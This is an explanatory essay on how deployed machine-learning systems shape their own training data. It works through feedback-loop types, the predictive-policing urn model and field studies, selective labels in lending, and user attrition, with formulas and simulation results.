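# Self-Reinforcing Effects of Deployed Machine Learning Systems, and Why They Are Hard to Contest or Undo

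## How a deployed learning system comes to shape its own data

Machine learning builds a predictive model from examples instead of hand-written rules. For example, a lender gathers records of past borrowers, and a fitting procedure finds the combination of income, debts and payment history that best separates those who repaid from those who did not. Lenders use such models to approve loans, employers to rank job applicants, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and online platforms to pick what to show next. People then act on the model's output, and their actions affect the records later used to build the next model. In such a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data that it or its successors later receive.

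### One record, from application to retraining

A bank considering a loan application wants to know how able the applicant is to repay. It can't observe that directly, so it collects measurable stand-ins such as income, existing debts and a credit score. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) denotes the hidden ability by θ and the measured features by x. The model is a function f that turns x into an estimated probability of repayment, ŷ = f(x). The bank then applies a decision rule, usually a cut-off. For example, it might approve the loan (d = 1) if ŷ is at least 0.80 and refuse it (d = 0) otherwise.

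A bank's model f gives an applicant with history x a score of 0.83, and the bank approves the loan. Three years later, the applicant has either repaid or defaulted. The bank records that outcome as y and adds the pair (x, y) to its dataset. When the bank next retrains the model on newer data, the pair changes f slightly, and the bank uses the new f to score the next applicant with a similar history.

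The bank refuses an applicant who scores 0.78, so it has no repayment or default to add to its training data. That applicant might have paid every instalment on time, but the next model will be trained without evidence either way.

### Fixed rules, frozen models and retrained ones

A fixed rule can do great damage without any such cycle. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, lists Australia's "robodebt" system, which miscalculated social security overpayments and pursued vulnerable people for the money, among real cases of algorithmic harm. The system relied on a formula that spread a year's income evenly over fortnights. Debt notices never altered that formula, so its many errors did not cause further errors, and correcting the rule would have stopped new ones.

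A model that engineers fit once and never update behaves much like a fixed rule. It retains the patterns in its training data and keeps making the same kind of mistake. But its decisions still determine which borrowers produce records, so a feedback loop forms once anyone trains a replacement on those records, even years later or at another firm.

Retraining alone does not create a feedback loop. A weather service can refit its model every night, but its forecasts don't affect the next day's temperature. Pagan and colleagues borrow a term from engineering and call this kind of case an open-loop system with memory, meaning that the dataset grows, but independently of the decisions. The loan model is a closed loop because the decision d determines whether (x, y) enters the dataset.

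Data also shift for reasons unrelated to any model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, separates shifts with outside causes, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients, from shifts caused by deployment, as when a triage system changes which patients arrive. In either case the analyst may notice only that accuracy has fallen, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model. This works well enough when the patients have aged, but when the model caused the shift, retraining completes the feedback loop because the new model learns from data that the old one helped to shape.

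The speed of a feedback loop depends on how often the model is updated. A bank that refits its model once a year completes at most one loop a year, and in effect fewer, because loans take years to mature. A platform that updates its recommendations continuously can complete many loops a day. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) singles out continuously updated systems, which feed clicks and likes straight back into the model's parameters, as places where bias can build on itself. Updating in batches leaves time for someone to compare the new model with the old one before release, but continuous updating has no such pause unless engineers build one in.

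### Where the decision re-enters the data

A decision can affect a record at several points. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on the subject and classify feedback loops by the point at which this happens.

In a sampling loop, a deployed system changes which people appear in its data. Voice assistants, for example, have worked less well for people with non-native accents. Some of those people stop using them, so the remaining recordings come mostly from native speakers, and a model trained on those recordings works even less well for the people who left. The loss is hard to notice because people who have left generate no complaints in the data.

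An individual loop changes the person (θ). For example, a news recommender that keeps offering one side of a political question may move the reader's opinion. A feature loop changes only the measurement (x). When a borrower repays a loan, their credit score rises, and they look better to the next lender whether or not their ability to repay has changed. Similarly, viewing time on a video platform depends on what the platform offers, so it would shift with the recommendations even if viewers' tastes stayed the same.

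The refused applicant was caught in a model loop, in which the system's decisions determine which cases enter its training data. A hiring model, for example, receives evidence about the skills of only the people the firm hired. In an outcome loop, the decision affects the outcome y before anyone records it. For example, a lender that rates a borrower as risky may still lend at a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

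The last of the six, the adversarial loop, is a variant of the individual and feature loops in which people deliberately respond to the decision rule. A loan applicant who opens several credit lines because they look good on file changes x but not θ. A student who studies mathematics after learning that a college rewards it changes θ. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to discourage the response, but Pagan and colleagues concede that the literature often blurs it. Many papers describe people as improving their qualifications when they mean only the observable signs of them.

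A single lending policy can at once change borrowers' finances, their scores, their chance of default, the bank's training set and the pool of people who apply.

### Loops that grow errors and loops that shrink them

A self-reinforcing loop enlarges an initial error or difference, and a self-correcting loop shrinks it. In the simplest version, each round of decisions and retraining multiplies an error e by a constant k, so that after t rounds

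e_t = k^t · e_0.

With k = 1.1, an error of 2 percentage points grows to about 5.2 points after ten rounds. With k = 0.9, it falls to about 0.7. The control engineering terms "positive feedback" and "negative feedback" can be confusing here, because some writers on fairness call a loop "negative" to mean that it does harm.

In practice, k is seldom constant. A group's share of a platform's users, for example, cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it stops growing and settles at that limit. The same system can also amplify changes under some conditions and dampen them under others. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether a loop settles and, if so, whether it settles in a desirable state.

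The researchers illustrate the point with a simulated platform that decides whether to recommend a certain video to each of 1,000 users. Each user has a true interest between 0 and 1. The platform predicts that interest from past clicks, recommends the video if the prediction exceeds 0.5, records the response and retrains. The users fall into two groups. The researchers switch on one kind of loop at a time.

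| Loop | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 504 of 1,000 users come from the less interested group | 89 of 1,000 after 10,000 steps, and stable from then on |
| Individual | Average interest of 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other | Interests polarise; the gap between the groups widens |
| Feature | Past clicks understate one group's interest by 0.2 | The understatement is close to zero after 50,000 steps |
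| Model | An uninformative model predicts 0.5 for everyone | Error vanishes quickly for the more interested group, much later for the other |
| Outcome | The model starts unbiased | Predictions settle about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other |

The feature loop removed a bias. Both groups had the same true interest, but the initial data on one of them were wrong. Each new response added accurate information until the error disappeared. The model loop also improved predictions, but unevenly. For a long time the platform recommended the video to few members of the less interested group, so it collected little data on them. The predictions for this group eventually improved because noise led the platform to recommend the video to a few users who would not otherwise have seen the recommendation.

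The sampling loop is harder to label. The two groups began almost equal in number, so the loop had no under-representation to amplify. It created the imbalance from a difference in interest and a rule that new users resemble existing ones.

These simulations are small and use hand-picked numbers, so they can't be used to estimate how often real loops correct themselves, but they show that whether a loop does so depends on how it is built. In the feature loop, the new observations were reliable evidence of what the platform wanted to know. In the outcome loop, the recommendation raised or lowered the chance of a click by 20 per cent, and the model learned that effect along with the user's interest, so more data of this kind would not have helped.

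### Older accounts of the same problem

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton called a prediction that brings about its own fulfilment a self-fulfilling prophecy. His best-known example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour of insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a borrower who is charged a higher interest rate because a model predicts default can default because of that rate. More recently, research on performative prediction has developed a formal theory of predictions that change what they predict.

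Merton's bank collapses after only one round of prediction. A prediction that affects its own outcome becomes part of a feedback loop when someone uses that outcome to make the next prediction, and then even a helpful prediction can mislead. Fybish and Susnjak compare two hospital models in their review. The first predicts death, and doctors who trust a grim forecast may withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The second predicts readmission, and staff follow up with high-risk patients, who then stay well at home. The review calls this second dynamic self-negating. That is different from self-correcting, because a hospital that retrained the model on these outcomes without recording who had received follow-up could conclude that such patients had never been at much risk.

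Computer scientists approached the problem through the study of bias. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds: pre-existing bias, which comes from institutions and social practice; technical bias, which comes from design constraints; and emergent bias, which appears only once people use a system. Friedman's definition, as Dobbe and colleagues quote it, traces emergent bias to a change in "societal knowledge, user population, or cultural values", so it describes a system that fails to keep up with changes in the world.

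Dobbe and colleagues treat emergent bias as a problem of dynamics. A decision-maker acts on an environment, observes the result, updates the model and acts again, so the system may cause the change that makes it biased. One of their examples is predictive policing, where arrest records help to decide where police go next. Two situations that call for different judgements about fairness can look identical in a snapshot of inputs, predictions and outcomes, and distinguishing them requires a causal or dynamic model. An audit at a single date may therefore miss a feedback loop. Engineers have methods for studying systems that they cannot switch off, such as aircraft and power grids, but Dobbe and colleagues warn that these methods may not transfer easily to societies, because societies respond more slowly and much of what drives them, such as the state of the economy, lies outside the model.

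### The wider case against deployed systems

Critics build on these mechanisms to argue that small differences grow over time and that patterns in past decisions become the standard by which a system judges new people. They also argue that systems become harder to change as budgets, skills, contracts and other software come to depend on them, and that control spreads over so many firms, agencies and users that none of them can easily steer the result. In their view, a reputation for objectivity and efficiency protects all of this from challenge.

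The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues in *Automating Ambiguity* (2021) that predictive models are inherently conservative because they rely on historical data, and that acting on their predictions produces a future that resembles the past. This argument does not require a feedback loop. In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), Davis, Williams and Yang describe how Amazon built a recruitment tool on ten years of its own employment data and found that it scored women lower than men. They call this a self-perpetuating cycle, but a male-dominated hiring record is enough to explain the result, even if the tool was never retrained on its own choices. They also hold that machine learning systems are "intrinsically self-perpetuating" because their decisions seem objective, their workings are opaque, and there is often no technical way to undo their outcomes. "Intrinsically" is too strong, since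 one simulated feedback loop eliminated its own initial bias. The three reasons are better read as conditions that may or may not hold in a given system.

The two accounts differ somewhat on who has control. *Algorithmic Reparation* describes power as held by a few but exercised diffusely, through institutions, policies and everyday dealings, so that harm seldom has one identifiable culprit. Birhane puts more emphasis on concentration, arguing that a few large corporations shape the systems, that the people being scored have little influence, and that responsibility should be assigned accordingly. If Birhane is right, control is less diffuse than it appears, and the appearance benefits those corporations.

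In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), Birhane argues that efficiency drives the adoption of these systems, and that turning contested social questions into mathematical ones gives the answers a "veneer of objectivity". Decisions about what counts as acceptable behaviour or ill health then look like technical sorting, and when the results harm people, institutions treat the harm as a side effect for engineers to fix. The people with the strongest reason to object often do not know that a system has scored them, or why they received that score.

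## How a small difference between two districts grows in predictive policing

Police departments have long used maps of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Predictive policing software replaces the map with a statistical model that forecasts where the next crimes will enter the records. Those records include both discovered and reported incidents. Discovered incidents are crimes that police record because officers were present, such as drug possession found during a search. Reported incidents are crimes that someone called in, such as a burglary. A department that patrols one street more often will discover more crime there, but it won't necessarily receive more calls from that street.

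The best-known software came from PredPol, an American company that later took the name Geolitica. Its model borrows from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes another nearby more likely. For a district r at time t, the predicted crime rate is

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i)),

where μ_r is the district's background rate and the sum runs over its past incidents, at times t_i. Each incident raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed that depends on ω. The borrowing leaves out one thing, which *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) takes from the journalist Caroline Haskins: seismographs are everywhere, so they register an earthquake wherever it happens. Police have no such instrument for crime.

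### Drug crime in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the PredPol algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They chose drug crime because health surveys provide information on it that doesn't depend on arrests. They estimated the number of drug users in each square of a grid by combining a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. The estimated users were spread across the city roughly in line with population, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

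Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the records, without any feedback loop.

To simulate a feedback loop, the researchers assumed that officers find more crime where they spend more time. Whenever the algorithm sent police to a square, they raised the number of crimes observed there by 20 per cent and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted squares and the others kept growing, compared with a run that left out the extra crimes.

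The 20 per cent figure was an assumption, and Oakland police never patrolled by these forecasts, because they had turned the technology down, as Motherboard reported in *Minority Retort*. Other objections were that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that it trains on crime reports rather than arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replied that the loop would appear even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That is sound, since the loop comes entirely from the added discoveries. Lum also replied that the Oakland data included drug incidents that led to no arrest. This reply is weaker, because drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so drug records depend on police attention much more than burglary records do, even when no arrest follows.

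### One officer, two districts and an urn

A simulation of one city can show that a feedback loop is possible without showing why it happens. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer who patrols one of two districts, A or B, each day. Balls in an urn represent past crime records, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the urn holds n_A red balls and n_B black balls, the chance of a patrol in A is n_A / (n_A + n_B). If the officer discovers a crime on patrol, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

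The model makes a generous assumption about the police. Officers who visit a district find crime at its true rate, λ_A or λ_B, so they don't search one population harder than the other. The aim is to give each district a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

Suppose first that the two rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first discovery is equally likely to come from either district. If it comes from A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and the next discovery comes from A with probability 2/3. The probability that the first two discoveries both come from A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability is the same for B, which leaves 1/3 for one discovery in each. After any number of discoveries, every possible division between the districts is equally likely. In the long run, the share of patrols in A settles at a value that may be anywhere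 between 0 and 100 per cent. One city might end up sending 90 per cent of its patrols to A and another 15 per cent, even though crime is identical in all four districts, and neither city could detect the mistake from its records.

The longer the starting record, the less the final share depends on chance. This share follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for values between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the starting counts. From 100 balls of each colour, A's share nearly always ends up between 43 and 57 per cent. From 60 red and 40 black, it ends up around 60 per cent, even though the districts have the same crime rate. When crime rates are equal, the urn on average preserves an old imbalance without enlarging it.

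### A difference of one percentage point

Now suppose that a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of turning up a crime and a visit to B an 11 per cent chance. When a new ball enters the urn, the probability that it is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B),

so the odds that it is black are 1.1 × n_B / n_A. A division of patrols can last only if new balls arrive in the same proportion as the balls already in the urn. Here the odds for B among the new balls are always 1.1 times its odds in the urn, so B's share keeps rising until it reaches 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1. A correct system would send B 52.4 per cent of patrols.

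The theorem is about a limit, however, and it gives no idea how long the urn takes to get there. To estimate that, let A and B stand for the numbers of balls and treat them as smooth quantities. The odds above become

dB/dA = 1.1 · B/A, or dB/B = 1.1 · dA/A.

Integrating both sides gives ln B = 1.1 ln A plus a constant, which is zero if the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Hence

B = A^1.1, and B/A = A^0.1.

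For the split to reach 99:1, A^0.1 must equal 99, so A must be 99^10, about 9 × 10^19, and B must be 99^11, about 9 × 10^21. That is roughly 10^22 recorded incidents in total, more than all the world's police forces will ever record. Even a two-to-one split takes 2^10 + 2^11 = 3,072 incidents, or 100 times as many if the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour.

Chance acts much faster, because a few early discoveries shift the urn's long-run path and later ones hardly move it back. If each district starts with one ball, district A still has about a 35 per cent chance of being ahead after 1,000 recorded incidents, despite its lower crime rate. The department would then have 1,000 records supporting the wrong conclusion that A has more crime.

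PredPol also gives less weight to older incidents. Ensign and colleagues imitate this by removing each ball with a fixed probability after each round, 1 per cent in their experiments. This stops the urn from filling up, so each new discovery keeps its influence. At rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the urn holds only about ten balls, and the odds shift towards B by about 0.1 per cent a day on average. At that pace, an even split would reach 99:1 in about 13 years, whereas it would take 10^22 incidents if no balls were removed. But with so few balls, one colour will usually disappear by chance before then. The officer then never visits that district again, even though it may be the one with more crime.

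For a more realistic case, Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's data. The Oakland area with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 balls and the runner-up with 379. Estimated drug use set the daily incident rates at 3.69 and 2.82, so the correct share of patrols for the first area is 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7 per cent. When only discovered incidents updated the urn, it converged on sending 100 per cent of patrols there. The researchers found similar results when balls never vanished, though convergence should be much slower. By the same kind of calculation as above, the first area's average share after 1,000 days would be about 70 per cent if balls never vanished, compared with about 94 per cent if they did.

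They also compared the first area with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 past incidents but an estimated rate of 2.36. The old records alone give the first area 99 per cent of patrols on the first day, when the correct share is 61 per cent, so most of the error is present before the feedback loop begins.

### Adding calls from the public

Most predictive systems also use reported incidents. Ensign and colleagues add them on the assumption that residents report crime at its true rate, wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose that both kinds of record carry equal weight and that x is the share of patrols in A. New records from A then arrive in proportion to λ_A(1 + x), where the 1 stands for calls, which come in every day, and the x for discoveries, which need a patrol. For B the corresponding figure is λ_B(2 − x). The urn settles when A's share of the new records equals its share of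 the old ones:

x = λ_A(1 + x) / [λ_A(1 + x) + λ_B(2 − x)],

which simplifies to

(λ_B − λ_A)x² − 2λ_B x + λ_A = 0.

With rates of 10 and 30 per cent, this becomes x² − 3x + 0.5 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is 0.177. The table applies the formula to the other cases.

| Crime rates, first and second district | Correct share for the first | Discovered incidents only | Both kinds, equal weight |
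|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 25% | 0% | 17.7% |
| 10% and 11% | 47.6% | 0% | 46.4% |
| Oakland, 3.69 and 2.82 a day | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland, 3.69 and 2.36 a day | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

When calls from the public are included, the share of patrols settles at a single value, regardless of the starting counts or early luck. If the two crime rates are close, the error is about one percentage point. If they are far apart, the error is still serious. At rates of 10 and 30 per cent, the first district gets almost a third fewer patrols than it should. Ensign and colleagues point out that departments buy forecasts because they expect crime rates to differ. The researchers still call this runaway feedback, but the term fits the first model much better.

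### Discarding records in proportion to patrols

If A receives 90 per cent of patrols, it will supply 90 per cent of the discovered incidents even when both districts have the same crime rate. Ensign and colleagues therefore propose that the department throw away 90 per cent of the incidents it discovers in A and 10 per cent of those it discovers in B. More generally, it keeps a discovery from A with probability 1 − x and one from B with probability x. New balls then enter the urn at the rates

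x · λ_A · (1 − x) for A, and (1 − x) · λ_B · x for B.

The patrol terms are the same on both sides, so they cancel and leave the ratio of λ_A to λ_B, which the department wanted to learn. Survey statisticians make the same kind of correction by giving less weight to people they were more likely to sample. Reported incidents do not depend on patrols, so the filter is not applied to them.

In simulations, the corrected urn settled around the right shares. The filter also worked on PredPol without any change to the software, because it affects only the input. The researchers simulated a year of policing 300 times, retraining PredPol each day on the previous 180 days of data. Without the filter, PredPol's allocations varied wildly from run to run, while with it they fluctuated around the correct share, still with considerable noise.

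A real police department would find these conditions hard to meet. It must know how it divided its patrols and label every record as discovered or reported. It must also accept losing data, since the filter discards 82 per cent of all discoveries when patrols are split 90:10 and crime rates are equal. The hardest condition is that a patrol must uncover the same fraction of crime in both districts. If officers in A stop and search more people per hour, the filter corrects for the number of hours but not for the extra searches, so the model will overestimate crime in A relative to B. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discoveries and reports do not track true crime rates.

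### Evidence from real patrols

In the urn model, patrols find crime but never prevent it. Police departments that use forecasts hope patrols will deter crime, in which case a targeted district may produce fewer new records instead of more. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) summarise the mixed results of field experiments in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell in the targeted places. One in Pittsburgh found that serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and 24 per cent in chronic ones. Officers there made 4 arrests in 20,000 hot spot patrols, too few to create much of a feedback loop. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) explains that the Pittsburgh researchers also guarded against a loop by forecasting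 only homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, because records of these crimes depend less on whether police are nearby.

The most direct evidence on race comes from Los Angeles, where police ran a randomized trial in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol for burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a human analyst picked them on the others, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the arrests on the two kinds of day and found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. The total number of arrests in each division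 was also about the same on both kinds of day, although the number inside the boxes differed.

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled, but the algorithm had also picked places with more reported crime, and arrests relative to reported crime stayed level or fell. Akpinar and colleagues note that the researchers had ties to PredPol. The trial is still good evidence that replacing the analyst's map with the algorithm's did not greatly change who was arrested in these divisions over several months. The totals for the boxes are small, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

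The trial is much weaker evidence about feedback. Algorithm days and analyst days took place in the same divisions, with the same accumulating crime records. If patrols on an algorithm day altered those records, the analyst had the altered records the next morning, and a comparison between days would tend to miss the effect. No division went without targeted patrols, either. Brantingham and colleagues report that they had no adequate data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, though they thought an unseen rise in these improbable. They also could not tell whether arrests were already biased before the trial, and they expected that a system trained on arrests or on discretionary offences might do worse. The doubled arrests in the boxes suggest why, since such a system would have recorded each extra arrest as confirmation of its forecast.

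### When victims do not call

In the urn model, victims' reports largely break the loop, but the model assumes that people in every district report the same fraction of crime. Akpinar and colleagues used a survey from Bogotá, Colombia, to examine what happens when reporting rates differ. Across the city's 19 districts, 5 to 18 per cent of people had been victims of a crime in the previous six months, and 13 to 33 per cent of victims had told the police.

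The researchers simulated six years of crime to match these figures, removed the crimes that nobody would have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime. In Usaquén, the district with the highest rate of victimization and the lowest reporting rate, it picked on average 20.4 per cent of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported, it picked 126.1 per cent of the true number. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it.

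Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth. But it often picked the wrong squares, because it adjusted every square in a district equally, regardless of how much crime had gone unreported in each one. A simple moving average of past crime produced much the same errors, so the errors are not specific to PredPol's formula.

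None of this involves feedback. Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate where police went or what they discovered, and the bias would stay the same size as long as reporting habits did not change. But the bias removes the fixed point that the urn model relied on. Reported incidents can keep a system's predictions stable but wrong, which may harm victims in a neglected district as well as residents of an over-patrolled one. One cannot assume in advance which districts these will be. American research that Akpinar and colleagues review does not consistently link poverty to lower reporting, and in one study assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim had the highest reporting rate.

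### Compared with what?

Without predictive software, most departments would still send patrols to places with many past crimes. This older practice, hot spots policing, uses the same records and can create the same feedback loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared the two methods in a simulation of Baltimore, a largely segregated city whose police began using predictive tools around 2018.

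The researchers used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing from January 2019. They used PredPol to represent predictive policing and kernel density estimation, which smooths past crimes into a map of where they cluster, to represent hot spots policing. One version of the hot spots method used a month of data and another used a year. An officer in the neighbourhood where a crime occurred had a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, and detected crimes were added to the next day's data. The eight settings combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and a 0 or 40 per cent chance that a crime would be reported.

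On average, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime, and in six it spread police most evenly across individual neighbourhoods. But that evenness declined over time in all eight settings with PredPol, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the one-year map. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings. A city that tried PredPol for a few months might reasonably prefer it, then regret the choice later if these trends continued. Semsar and colleagues did not run the simulation long enough to see whether they would, because over longer periods it would have been hard to separate real changes in crime from the effects of the feedback loop.

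The direction of the bias also varied. When PredPol trained on aggravated assaults, police moved towards Black neighbourhoods. When it trained on all crimes, they moved towards White ones in most settings, though Black neighbourhoods still had more police on average in most of the simulations. Mount Vernon and Canton were among the places that most often received a larger share of police than of crime when PredPol trained on all crimes. The racial gap sometimes narrowed for a while because police were leaving the group that had started with more of them, but the researchers suspect that it would have widened again, with the other group having more police. Which neighbourhoods receive more police because of a feedback loop depends on the city, the type of crime and the algorithm, so Lum and Isaac's result for Oakland can't be used to predict the direction of the bias elsewhere.

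Unlike the Oakland study, the Baltimore study treats police records as a complete list of crimes. This is a weakness because, if police watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, the simulation counts the resulting difference in records as a real difference in crime and measures fairness against it. The study also assumes the same reporting rate in every neighbourhood, which the Bogotá survey makes hard to believe, and leaves out deterrence.

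Relying on human judgement does not necessarily prevent this feedback either. González, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in a preliminary draft of *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, asked 182 Colombian police captains to guess which of two fictitious neighbourhoods had more crime. The captains could look up the number of reports and the fraction of crimes that residents reported. They were right 77 per cent of the time when the raw counts pointed to the correct answer and 41 per cent when they had to adjust for the reporting rate. When their guesses also affected how much crime became visible in the next round, and one area started out more visible, 37 per cent of the captains locked into a self-reinforcing overestimate, even though no algorithm was involved. An algorithm that made the adjustment for them did not help on average, because the officers who most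 needed its advice tended to override it.

### Where police use such tools in 2026

In a 2014 survey cited by Motherboard, 38 per cent of American police departments said they already used predictive policing, and 70 per cent expected to adopt it within two to five years. Richmond and Milpitas, both near Oakland, ended their contracts with PredPol. An analysis summarised by Northeastern University found that, of 23,631 forecasts Geolitica made in 2018 for Plainfield, New Jersey, fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. Police had not patrolled the forecast locations, so deterrence cannot explain the misses.

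Predictive policing continues under other names. In November 2026 the American company SoundThinking was still selling ResourceRouter, software for "data-driven deployment" of patrols, and its promotional material features officers from South Bend and Worcester discussing how they use it. SoundThinking (2024) has said that ResourceRouter avoids the biases of older predictive tools because it combines crime records with other kinds of data to "objectively identify high-risk areas". The additional data may well weaken the feedback loop, but they do not remove it if the inputs still include incidents that officers discover on patrol. Outsiders can seldom check whether they do. The Markup (2021) reported that few independent reviews of such software exist because the companies have not released their raw data.

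*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime model at Britain's West Midlands Police as a deployed example of hot spot mapping, and warns of feedback loops when the data come from stop and search. Other systems single out people instead of places, which some jurisdictions, including the European Union, restrict by law. In September 2026 Techdirt relayed a report by 404 Media that predictive units of the US Border Patrol analyse Americans' financial records and pass tips to local police, who then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. If the results of those stops go back into the analysis, almost all of the new records will be incidents that police discovered themselves, with no calls from the public to dampen the feedback loop.

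## When decisions hide or cause the outcomes a model learns from

In the urn model, police can still learn about crimes in a district they stop patrolling, because residents can phone them in. A bank has no similar source of information about the applicants it refuses, so its records show repayments and defaults only for the people it approved. Such outcomes are called selective labels, where a "label" is the machine learning term for the outcome a model is meant to predict. Similarly, courts find out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge grants release.

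Other decisions leave a complete record of outcomes but change the outcomes themselves. For example, a high interest rate can cause the default that seems to justify it. Whether a decision hides outcomes or changes them, a model can fit its data perfectly and still mislead the people who use it.

### Twenty loans and a wrong refusal

Suppose a lender will serve any group of applicants in which at least 80 per cent repay, and it tries out a new group with 20 loans. The group's true repayment rate is 85 per cent, so the lender ought to continue. If X is the number of borrowers who repay, the lender sees a rate below 80 per cent whenever X is 15 or less. The probability of that, summing over k from 0 to 15, is

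P(X ≤ 15) = Σ C(20, k) · 0.85^k · 0.15^(20 − k) ≈ 0.17.

So there is a 17 per cent chance that the lender gives up on a group it should have served. It then stops lending to these applicants and gets no more evidence about them. In the trials that fail, the observed repayment rate averages about 72 per cent, and the lender reuses that figure every time it retrains.

Suppose instead that the true rate is 75 per cent, so the lender ought to stop. There is a 41 per cent chance that at least 16 of the 20 borrowers repay and the lender carries on. This error is more likely than the first, but it doesn't last, because the lender keeps making loans and seeing whether they are repaid. A further 500 loans have less than a 1 per cent chance of showing a repayment rate of 80 per cent or more. The lender loses money until it corrects this mistake, whereas wrongly refusing loans can harm applicants indefinitely.

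The wrong refusal doesn't grow either, because its k is exactly 1 in the equation e_t = k^t · e_0. But a lender that tries out 100 groups like the first one will wrongly shut out about 17 of them, and an audit of its loan book won't reveal these mistakes because none of the people it misjudged are in the book. Extending the trial to 100 loans lowers the chance of a wrong refusal to about 7 per cent. Checking the running total more often raises that chance, since each check is another opportunity to stop after a bad run.

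In practice, lenders can learn something about the applicants their models would reject. If a competitor approves one of them, the repayment may appear in a shared credit file. A lender can also approve a few low-scoring applicants at random to see whether they repay. Even then, lenders learn the outcomes slowly. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the theory, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that a bank can see immediately how applicants' finances have changed since it introduced a model, but may wait years to learn whether their risk of default has changed too.

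### Groups that leave a service

People also drop out of the data by choice, like the non-native speakers who gave up on voice assistants. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues worked out the mathematics in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). In their model, the number of users from group k in the next round is

n_k(t + 1) = n_k(t) · r(L_k) + b_k.

Here L_k is the system's average error for the group, b_k is the number of newcomers, and r(L_k) is the share of users who stay, which falls as the error rises. The company retrains each round to minimise the average error over its current users, so a group that shrinks has less influence on the next model.

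Suppose two groups each gain 100 users a round, and each round 90 per cent of group A stays but only 80 per cent of group B. Each group settles at the size where departures equal arrivals, which is 100/0.1 = 1,000 users for A and 100/0.2 = 500 for B. The company now has twice as much reason to reduce A's errors as B's. If retraining raises A's retention to 95 per cent and lowers B's to 60 per cent, the groups settle at 2,000 and 250, and B falls from a third of all users to a ninth. The average error may well have fallen, because most of the people who had the worst service have left and are no longer counted.

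How far the loop runs this way depends on how readily people leave. Users who have no alternative, or who hardly notice the errors, stay in the data, and the imbalance stops growing early. As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed that the company minimise the error for the worst-served subset of users above a certain size, instead of the average error. The company can do this without knowing who belongs to which group.

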